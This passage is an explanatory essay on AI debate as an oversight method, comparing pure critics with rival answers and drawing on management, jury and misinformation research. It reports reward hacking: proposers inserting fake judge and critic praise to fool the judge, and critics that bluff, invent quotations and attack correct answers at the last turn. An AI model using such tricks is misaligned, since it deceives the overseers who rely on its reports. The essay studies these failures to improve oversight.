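| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer, without a judge | 64.6% |

After a fixed-side debate, the judges did about as well as tossing a coin between the two answers. Disagreement resolution was clearly better, but always taking the stronger model's first answer would have been better still. That requires knowing which model is stronger, and it would fail if the two were evenly matched. When Jiang and colleagues selected questions so that each model was right about half the time, disagreement resolution averaged 59% across their tests and debate 42%, so the discussion did help.

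The judge contributed very little and took the models' agreement on trust. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607, whether it was right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol assumes that models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and that a dishonest model could defeat it as easily as it could defeat debate. In a comparison using one pair of debaters, the weakest judge on each set of questions gained about 6 points from disagreement resolution, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. A judge who can follow an argument apparently benefits from hearing the objections, which it doesn't hear when the debaters settle the matter between themselves.

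### A critique or a rival answer

The most direct test of whether a critic needs an answer of its own would compare a critic who only attacks with one who must also defend a rival answer, using the same models and tasks for both. Nobody appears to have run this test, but two experiments come fairly close.

In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako used the same models to test debates with one proposed answer and debates with two, on programming tasks and ARC puzzles. All participants chose their own positions, and the judge could accept both answers or reject both. In the two-answer format, verdicts were significantly less accurate after debate than after consultancy in six of eight comparisons, and no different in the other two. In the one-answer format, debate did worse in five of eight comparisons, about the same in two and better in one, where the debaters had picked the best of four drafts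 of each speech. Debate therefore did slightly less badly when the critic had no answer to defend, but it did poorly in both formats. The judges were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-4B also gained nothing from critics in the May study.

Judges did worst in two-answer debates when both answers were wrong. In those cases, with GPT-5 models on the programming tasks, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after two separate consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge seeing two confident debaters answer each other and concluding that one of them must be right. A critic with no answer of its own does not create that impression.

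Faulty tasks may account for part of this. One task called for a program that generates every date in a range, including the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, the correct output is ten dates, but the hidden test was written for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but this counted as an error because the programs failed the test. In May, Elasky and colleagues attributed the high rate of false acceptances in the earlier experiment to such faults.

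For the other comparison, a preliminary test in the May study, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own program without seeing the first one. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 0.695 with one consultant and 0.717 with two, a difference that could easily be chance. With a critic instead of the second consultant, it was 0.833. For the smaller pair, the second consultant lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638, whereas a critic left it about the same. On these tasks, a capable judge gained more from criticism of one program than from seeing a second program without any criticism.

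Neither experiment tests a debater who both gives an answer and critiques someone else's. The February debaters could criticise each other but had little incentive to. In their June post, Elasky and colleagues say they dropped the two-answer format because debaters whose success depends only on their own final answer have no reason to engage with anyone else's.

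## What happens when critics are trained to win

The critics in those experiments were ready-made models, and they rarely objected to a correct solution. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a reward for each attempt, and gradually becomes more likely to do whatever earned the most. A critic trained this way may not stay honest, because its reward usually depends only on whether it wins.

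### What the critic earns

In a typical set-up, the judge votes several times on each debate. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes that accept its answer, and the critic receives

1 − *r*.

If six votes out of eight accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the proposer correctly says that 17 × 4 is 68, and the judge accepts this 95% of the time if the critic agrees. The critic then earns 0.05 on average. If it instead complains that the proposer skipped an essential step, and the complaint lowers acceptance to 70%, it earns 0.30, so training will reinforce the complaint.

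An objection like this is a spurious critique, which attacks something correct because the attack may persuade the judge. It is one form of judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Spurious critiques would fail against a judge who never made mistakes, and rewarding critics for winning would do no harm. But a fallible judge gives the critic a reason to attack every answer. Even when the answer is wrong, the critic will prefer a false objection to a true one if the judge finds the false one more convincing.

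Spurious critiques do not necessarily stop the proposer from learning. As with the harsh judge described earlier, the rewards still favour right answers as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards, so a critic that narrows the gap between these acceptance rates slows the learning but does not reverse it. If the critic wins every debate, no solution is rewarded and the proposer learns nothing.

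### Spurious critiques in a small experiment

In July 2026, a small research team published one of the first experiments of this kind. A proposer wrote a solution to a competition math problem, a critic responded, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. Some debates also included a reply from the proposer and a second response from the critic. The proposer and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B.

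For comparison, the team trained two proposers without a critic. The judge rewarded one directly, as in consultancy, and the other was rewarded according to the true answers. The team expected these runs to mark the worst and best results debate might achieve.

The share of correct proposals on problems kept out of training rose in all the runs, and both kinds of debate finished between the two comparison runs. When the Qwen model also served as the judge, the results were too close to tell apart. That judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

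Meanwhile the judge's verdicts got worse. After the first 50 training steps of the longer debates, the weak judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often calling it an incomplete proof. In the longer debates it also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then denounce the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

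The team blamed the rules, under which the critic gained nothing by being honest and always had the last word. If they are right, other models would probably behave the same way under the same rules, and a stronger judge would only delay that behavior.

The evidence that debate caused the rise in accuracy is weak. The team ran each version once, spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, and did not test a critic that stayed the same throughout training. The evidence for spurious critiques is stronger, since they appeared with both judges and are directly visible in the transcripts.

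### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August, a team at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained one model, about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both proposer and critic. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the feedback came from a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems were similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them, and the model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

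Kenton and colleagues chose hard problems so that the model would have something to learn. They think the Qwen model in the July experiment could already solve most of the problems it was given, and that this led the team to handicap it by allowing only short reasoning.

Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising, while its accuracy rose at first, then fell. It began to insert remarks written as if by the judge or an approving critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

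One such solution was for a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer answered 2⁷ = 128, since any of the first seven letters might remain. It overlooked that the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. Counting those cases gives 704. The proposer then added a long passage in which an imaginary critic finds no flaws and an imaginary judge praises the logic, and the real judge accepted the answer.

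With a critic in the game, accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The highest accuracy on problems kept out of training was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone. A proposer whose rewards came from the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

of the gap, or 45%. The gain of two points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. On tasks without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

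### How well the judge held up

To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *A* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *B* the wrong answers it accepts, *C* the right answers it rejects and *D* the wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is

(*A* × *D* − *B* × *C*) / √((*A* + *B*)(*A* + *C*)(*B* + *D*)(*C* + *D*)).

The score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It falls when either debater fools the judge, as an invented example with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones shows.

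| Judge | Right answers accepted, out of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 63 | 9 | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 | 27 | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 14 | 0 | 0.26 |

The coefficient fell steadily during training when the judge worked alone, but stayed stable for much longer with debate. In debate, the judge kept reasoning through the solution and the critique step by step, whereas without a critic its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

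Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The team trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch taught the proposer to solve problems. A proposer that learns more slowly will also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Slow learning would not explain the higher peak, however. The peak figures combine four debate runs and three runs with the judge alone, but there was only one run with true answers, so the 45% is a rough estimate.

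### What the critics learned

The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. A critic whose prompt matched its reward, asking for the strongest case against every solution, ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the standard prompt's instruction.

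The trained critics did find real flaws. In one debate, the task was to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer derived a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic objected that it could not, because at that limit an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer. The critic never gave the true minimum, so this was a successful pure refutation.

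In another debate the solution was correct, but the critic accused the proposer of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge checked the case, found no contradiction and accepted the solution. Critics also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

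These results depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict it. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. But a short limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

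### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words. The critic now bluffed boldly, making up quotations from the solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge.

Adding a turn in which the proposer answered the critique helped. The judge's verdicts were most reliable with this reply, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. Proposal accuracy followed the same order, and with the reply it almost matched the accuracy reached with the normal judge without a reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, since that judge was already doing well.

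This gives some support to the July team's complaint about the last word, because the extra turn let the proposer speak last. But the extra turn also gave the judge more information, so the experiment does not show which change helped. The proposer also started using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the reply.

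### Critics paid to tell the truth

To see whether critics could do better, the team used the true answers to train one on solutions from a fixed proposer. The critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for correctly labelling each solution right or wrong. In another version, it earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions and attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

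The critic was evidently better at recognising the truth than at conveying it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. The judge may also have been hard to persuade because it had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A real flaw in one step did not settle that question, so even after accepting the critic's point, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself.

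If persuading a judge of the truth is this slow even for a critic rewarded for doing so, a critic rewarded only for winning will probably find tricks sooner. Another result supports this. When the team trained the proposer without a critic on a fifth of the problems, its skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. A critic that has learned to call solutions incomplete can likewise make that complaint about any solution.

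The team also tried two ways to help the judge without a critic, and neither worked on these problems. In the first, the judge saw two solutions and had to choose the better one. The proposer learned to exploit this even faster, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write short numbered steps. Accuracy was lower and then declined more steeply.

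### Whether it matters if the critic lies

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, team members Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton argue that a lying critic may be acceptable as long as the proposer's answers turn out right. They point out that users will see only the proposer's first answer once training is over, and that the rest of the debate exists to provide an accurate reward. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. If the critic attacks every solution as hard as it can, only solutions that stand up to the attack will earn high rewards.

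Under this argument, the only goal is accurate proposals, not accurate verdicts. The July experiment offers some support for it, since proposals improved even as the judge rejected more correct ones. One of DeepMind's runs with the weakened judge, in which the critic was prompted to mislead the judge, also offers some support. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

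Brown-Cohen and Kenton themselves raise the main objection, which is that their critics fell short of the ideal of a determined attorney. Alongside specific criticisms, the critics used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a catastrophic flaw. When the team did not limit the length of critiques, accuracy collapsed during training. But a limit strict enough to prevent this may also stop the critic from explaining real flaws, and the proposer could then learn to produce answers whose flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

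The critic's lies are therefore harmless only while they succeed less often against right answers than against wrong ones. If they succeed equally often against both, the judge learns nothing from the proposer's loss, and the proposer has no reason to prefer right answers, as the earlier table of critics' success rates showed. In mathematics, the researchers could see that this had not happened by comparing the proposer's answers with the true ones, but they could not do that for an open-ended research question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a more powerful judge, kept out of training, could be used in place of the true answers on such tasks, but it might share the weaker judge's weaknesses.

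The argument also does not apply to people who want to read the debates. In the experiments without training, one critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate, but those critics were free to agree. A critic that has learned to condemn everything would not be much help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

### Whether critics need training at all

If training teaches critics to bluff, developers might train only the proposer. Arcadia Alignment tested this idea in July 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 questions, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some debates, 20 replies to each critique. The questions covered programming, ARC puzzles and proofs in the computer language Lean. The debates tested pure refutation, since critics had to argue that the solution was wrong and could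 not concede.

The substitute, called best-of-*n*, imitates training by picking the most successful of several attempts. To imitate a trained critic, the team took *n* of the 50 critiques at random, allowing repeats, and used the one that did the proposer the most harm. If *k* is a critique's rank, from 1 for the least persuasive to 50 for the most, the chance of using it is

(*k*/50)*ⁿ* − ((*k* − 1)/50)*ⁿ*.

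With *n* = 10, the most persuasive critique appears 18% of the time, and one of the top five appears 65% of the time. The team selected the proposer's solutions in the same way and could adjust the pressure on each side separately.

The selected solutions were generally more accurate when the judge had a critic than when it relied on its own opinion alone. Selecting the most persuasive critiques added almost nothing. A reply from the proposer helped on the programming problems and ARC puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs, and selecting the best replies again made little difference. Arcadia Alignment calls its results on selecting critiques inconclusive, because a test of this size could miss a small gain.

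Even the critic with no selection had an advantage, because the team averaged the judge's scores over many critiques of the same solution. A researcher commented under the post that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique had hardly any, except in programming debates with replies. Several ordinary critiques may therefore be more useful than a single very persuasive one.

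Selection can favour a critique that contains an error, as one of the programming problems shows. A walker moves at random on a star-shaped network, and the program must compute the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point. The proposer used a wrong formula, which gives 6 for a star with just two outer points. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 for this case and concluded that the formula was right there by accident. The judge still gave the proposer a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed that the correct value for this case was 4, and the judge lowered the proposer's chance to zero. The true value is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first outer point, one to return to the centre and an average of three more to reach the other outer point. The stronger critique was right that the formula failed but gave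 the wrong number, and the judge did not notice the error.

DeepMind's results seem to contradict Arcadia Alignment's. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with fixed critics was no better than using the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic must train along with the proposer. The two findings are compatible if the proposer needs time to learn how to get past a fixed critic, since an untrained critic may then be good enough at first and fail later. Best-of-*n* chooses, separately for each question, among solutions the proposer would have written anyway, so it cannot produce a proposer that has learned over thousands of debates what a particular critic tends to miss.

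### Checking the critique

One remedy is to judge the critique as well as the answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) needed to do this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. Experts had scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The model listed the faults it found and gave its own score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores. It could therefore earn the full reward by giving 0 to a proof the experts had scored 0, even if every fault it listed was imaginary.

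Shao and colleagues used experts' ratings of the first grader's reports to train another grader, which checked whether the faults in a report existed and whether they justified the score. They call this meta-verification. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by this quality rating, so a correct score with invented faults earned little or nothing. The average quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate.

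The second grader both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the first may partly have learned to produce whatever the second scored highly. More reassuringly, in the last two rounds of training, the team replaced human scoring with an automatic procedure that required several checks to confirm each reported fault, and its scores agreed well with those of experts. Shao and colleagues also say that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and debate needs this to be true for its judge. But they had experts' scores to start from, and their grader was rewarded for accuracy, not for defeating the proposer. Nobody yet knows whether meta-verification would restrain a critic that is rewarded for every rejection.

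### Making the critic name a testable fault

*RLAC* (2025) keeps the contest between proposer and critic but replaces the judge, who can be persuaded, with an external checker. The critic names one possible error, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and the checker tests only that point. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the proposer gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

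The method treats an answer as right only if it passes every relevant test. Let *R*(*a*, *c*) be 1 if answer *a* passes test *c* and 0 if it fails. Then *a* is right if

min over *c* of *R*(*a*, *c*) = 1.

As in the 2018 proposal, the critic needs only one successful reply, which here is a test that makes this minimum 0.

In one experiment, models wrote eight-sentence biographies and the checker compared the disputed statement with Wikipedia. With the larger of two models, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 87% but made nearly six times as many checks. The experiment used the smaller model to compare different critics and checkers.

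| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Checker that answers at random | 19.8 | 12.8 | 61% |
| Critic that does not change | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Critic that trains with the proposer | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

With the unchanging critic, the proposer raised its score partly by stating fewer facts. It also learned to avoid whatever that critic looked for, and the checker soon dismissed about 81% of the critic's accusations. When the critic trained too, the checker dismissed about 60%. In a similar experiment with programs, the share of an unchanging critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% in three rounds, while the share for a critic in training stayed above 39%. These results support DeepMind's conclusion that a critic has to keep up with the proposer.

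Training with the random checker left the proposer slightly worse than no training, which suggests that the method depends heavily on reliable checking. Wikipedia can settle a date of birth, and running a program can settle whether it fails on a given input. But developers want debate mainly for questions where no such checker exists. For those questions, a fallible judge would have to test the fault the critic names, and the critic could again exploit the judge's mistakes. Even so, a judge who has to decide one specific point is harder to distract with general abuse.

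### Penalties and closing statements

The July team proposed two changes to the rules but had not yet tested them. One is a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. Suppose the critic earns nothing if it concedes, gains 1 if an objection succeeds and loses *c* if it fails. If the objection succeeds with probability *w*, making it pays on average only when

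*w* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With a penalty of 3, the critic should object only if it expects to succeed more than 75% of the time, which would discourage nitpicking. But success depends on the judge's verdict, so the penalty would also discourage a true objection that the judge has only a 60% chance of understanding, while still allowing a false one that succeeds 90% of the time. DeepMind's finding that critics struggle to convey the truth suggests that many true objections could be lost this way. Elasky and colleagues' critics made few false objections when told that they would lose by wrongly disputing a correct program, but they had not trained under that penalty.

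The team also proposes that both sides write their closing statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The critic could then no longer tailor its final attack to the proposer's closing statement. But it could still save a new accusation for its own, and the proposer would have no chance to answer. The rule would work better if the judge ignored any objection that first appeared in a closing statement.

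## Whether human judges need a rival explanation

A judge may understand an honest critic's true objection and still believe the answer. This could happen if people are reluctant to give up one explanation before they have another to replace it. A critic that defends no answer would then be at a disadvantage, however good its objections were. Most of the relevant experiments studied business decisions, criminal trials and corrected news reports rather than AI, and few measured whether people reached the truth.

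### Criticising a plan or proposing another

Managers can test a plan in two ways that resemble the two debate formats. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises the plan without proposing another. In dialectical inquiry, someone draws up a counter-plan from different assumptions, and the group debates both plans. Suppose a company wants to open shops abroad because it expects wages there to rise. A devil's advocate would attack the wage forecast. In dialectical inquiry, someone would assume that wages will stay flat and argue for a different plan, such as selling online.

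Richard Cosier, a management researcher, pointed out that dialectical inquiry, unlike devil's advocacy, requires a specific alternative, and suggested that groups might get the same benefits without one. In one of his experiments, he found no significant difference between the methods overall. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups using either method made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

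Later experiments did not consistently favor either method. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested fast-rising middle managers and found that both methods again beat consensus, but this time neither was better than the other. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a planning task and found that, contrary to the 1986 result, devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, although the groups took longer. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry.

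Surprisingly, criticism alone led groups to consider more alternatives than a counter-plan did. A counter-plan may lead groups to think they must choose between two plans, just as model judges seemed to assume that one of two confident debaters must be right.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy found that people made better judgements if they had heard a devil's advocate, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies over fifty years. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while studies of real organisations support dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also offers a counter-plan. Fjermestad observes that leaders took part in the real decisions but not in the experiments, which might explain the difference. But a company that did well with a counter-plan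 cannot know how it would have done with only a critic, so the experiments are better evidence.

Most of these studies relied on people to rate the quality of a decision, because a business case has no known correct answer. In some early experiments, people learned to predict a number from several clues, and researchers measured accuracy by comparing the predictions with the true values. Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted that the results were inconsistent and might depend on the order in which people received the material, and they doubted that such experiments represented the two methods properly. Overall, the management research gives little reason to think that a critic needs a counter-plan.

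### Sincere disagreement

A devil's advocate is playing a part, and listeners usually know it. Nemeth, Rogers and Brown (2001) found that sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas than assigned devil's advocates did. Before making a decision, groups also tend to look for information that supports what they already favour. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

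The sincere dissenters had a real doubt, but they also favoured a different option, so this result does not show whether the doubt or the rival answer helped. The experiment also measured what people looked for, not whether they decided correctly.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006). Groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others had four good and six bad. But in most groups, each student started with only three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. These groups could identify the best candidate only by pooling what their members knew.

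| Situation before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 | 100% |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 | 62% |
| Members disagreed, and all favoured weaker candidates | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| All members favoured the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Even a wrong rival answer could therefore help by getting people to share what they knew, including facts about the best candidate. But a 26% success rate is about what a group would achieve by picking one of the four names at random. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985) found no benefit from disagreement, with 12% of divided groups choosing correctly compared with 24% of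 united groups.

A rival answer helped far more when it was right. The students who favoured the best candidate had reached that view on their own, so they may have been better judges, which could explain some of the advantage. Debate rules can require a second answer but cannot ensure that it is right. None of the groups included a member who only criticised, so the results don't show whether a critic would have started an equally useful discussion.

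### Jurors and stories

Jurors hear evidence in a jumbled order and with gaps. According to *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987), they turn it into a story about what happened, then look for the verdict that fits the story best. According to *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996), jurors are confident in a story when it accounts for most of the evidence, is consistent, plausible and complete, and has no equally good rival. If the best story does not establish every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should return the default verdict of not guilty.

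The defence can therefore expose gaps and contradictions in the prosecution's story, or tell a story of its own so that the prosecution's is no longer the only good one. The theory does not imply that a juror needs a second story before giving up the first.

It does imply that a case is more persuasive when it is easy to follow as a story. To test this, Pennington and Hastie played 130 students a summary of a murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence. The summary had 50 sentences of evidence for each side. Each side's sentences came either in the order the events had happened or in the order witnesses had described them at the real trial. The table shows how many students chose "guilty".

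| | Defence in order of events | Defence in order of witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in order of events | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in order of witnesses | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same 100 sentences, so the right verdict was the same for all of them. In one group, 78% chose murder and 22% chose not guilty, while in another the figures were 31% and 69%. Whichever verdict was right, the order of the sentences changed the share of students who reached it by 47 percentage points, even though the order had no bearing on which story was true. Students who heard both sides in order of events were more confident than the others, regardless of their verdict.

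A story can change what people think they heard. In another experiment that Pennington and Hastie describe, people often "recognised" sentences that fitted the story behind their verdict but had not been in the evidence. A judge who accepts a debater's story may likewise remember support for it that nobody gave.

### Naming another suspect

Tenney, Cleary and Spellman (2009), in *This Other Dude Did It!*, compared refutation alone with refutation plus a rival suspect. They gave 253 students the transcript of an invented trial of a man accused of murdering his wife. The evidence against him included fingerprints on the weapon, a history of domestic violence and no sign of a break-in. In the basic version, the defence answered each piece of evidence and argued that there was reasonable doubt. In the others, it also argued that one, two or three of the witnesses could have killed her. One of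 these was her stepbrother, a gambler; her death made him the main heir in his mother's will.

When the defence only refuted the case against Wilson, 73% of the students found him guilty. When it also named one other suspect, only 35% did. Naming two or three made no significant further difference. The students still thought Wilson more likely to be guilty than any of the other suspects, so a rival explanation can change a verdict even when people find it less likely than the original one.

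This need not be irrational. Hahn and Hartmann (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt and Alternative Hypotheses*, use probability theory to examine how learning about a possible alternative can change a belief without any new evidence for that alternative. Suppose a juror starts out undecided, and thinks that evidence like this would turn up with probability 0.8 if Wilson is guilty and 0.02 if he is innocent. The probability of guilt is then

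0.8 / (0.8 + 0.02) = 0.98.

The juror then hears about the stepbrother and sees that the evidence would be less surprising if Wilson were innocent than it had seemed. If the second figure rises from 0.02 to 0.1, the probability of guilt falls to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89.

Wilson is still by far the most likely culprit, but a 0.89 probability of guilt is below the 0.91 that Blackstone's ratio requires, so the juror should now acquit. If a critic only attacks the evidence, the juror has to think of the stepbrother without help.

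Tenney and colleagues measured persuasion, not accuracy. Laura Wilson is fictional, so neither 73% nor 35% can be closer to the truth. The versions with another suspect also contained new evidence, such as the will, which may account for part of the effect. Tenney and colleagues warn that a weak alternative can make jurors more confident of guilt, because they may conclude that the defence has nothing better to offer.

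Pure refutation also depends on jurors applying the presumption of innocence, and some may not. Stanley Brodsky, a trial consultant who commented on the article by Tenney and colleagues, once asked prospective jurors in a rural county whether a murder defendant should have to prove his innocence, whatever the law says. Over 40% agreed. In August 2026, *Beyond a reasonable doubt* reported how 220 lay people defined the reasonable-doubt standard. Some mentioned explanations other than guilt, while others mentioned the strength of the proof or the amount of doubt.

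A refutation can be persuasive without naming another suspect. Jung, Allison and Bohn (2013), in *Legal Decision-Making on Crimes Involving an Alibi*, gave 317 students summaries of invented cases and found fewer guilty verdicts when physical evidence supported the defendant's alibi. A sound alibi shows that the accusation is false, not just that the case for it is weak, so jurors do not need to know who committed the crime. The experiment did not compare the effect of an alibi with that of naming another suspect, and it too measured only persuasion.

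### Explaining the evidence without naming a culprit

A defence lawyer can also explain the evidence without saying who committed the crime. In 1995 a jury acquitted the former football star O. J. Simpson of murdering his ex-wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and Ronald Goldman. The defence suggested that professional killers connected with drug dealers might have done it. But Hastie and Pennington think two other stories mattered more: that the police planted blood and other evidence, and that careless technicians contaminated the samples. Either story could explain much of the physical evidence.

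Hastie and Pennington based this account on jurors' remarks after the trial and call it speculative. They also found hints that some jurors had no definite alternative in mind and acquitted because parts of the prosecution's story were vague or incomplete. Refutation alone was apparently enough for those jurors.

In another of Brodsky's examples, a white witness had identified a Black defendant from a single photograph. When asked what made her certain, she mentioned only features common to many Black people. The defence attributed her confidence to racial stereotyping. Jurors could then see how she could be sure and still be wrong, and the defence did not have to produce another suspect.

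Tenney and colleagues agree that a rival explanation need not involve a suspect, and say that people want to know how and why something happened. In a debate, a critic can likewise explain why a false answer looked right without defending a different one. The experiment on Wilson's trial does not test such explanations separately.

### Corrections with and without an alternative

Psychologists have found a similar pattern when people learn that something they read was false. In a typical experiment, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They read that a closet held flammable chemicals, and later read a correction withdrawing that claim. When they are then asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the chemicals. In an early study of this kind by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988), about 30% of participants relied on the withdrawn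 claim, and 97% of those could recall the correction.

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, investigated why people keep using false information after it has been corrected. People did so when the information helped to explain the event, but not when the reports mentioned it only in passing. In two further experiments, giving a plausible alternative cause reduced the effect more than only denying the false one. For example, readers who learn that someone set the fire deliberately no longer need the chemicals to explain it.

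Another explanation is that readers may wonder why a report included a claim and then denied it. Bush, Johnson and Seifert consider such reports in *The Implications of Corrections: Then Why Did You Mention It?* Explaining how the mistake arose could answer that question without giving another cause for the fire.

The basic effect seems reliable. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated Johnson and Seifert's first experiment in France and also found that corrected information still influenced what people inferred. But that experiment did not compare corrections that included an alternative explanation with corrections that didn't, so the replication does not confirm the result most relevant to debate.

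These experiments come closer to measuring accuracy than the jury studies, because researchers can count how often people use retracted information. But readers have no reason to doubt the correction or the alternative explanation. A dishonest critic might deny a true report and offer a false cause, and the same preference for a complete explanation could then lead people away from the truth.

### Explaining a mistake in an AI's answer

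An AI critic could use what these studies suggest without defending a rival answer. If a proposer writes that 17 × 4 is 58, the critic can object and explain that the proposer carried 1 instead of 2. Since 4 × 7 is 28, carrying the 2 makes the first digit of the product 6, not 5. The judge learns how the mistake happened and can check the explanation, but isn't given the full product. Like the example that Bhāviveka found missing from Buddhapālita's argument, the explanation makes the objection easier to follow.

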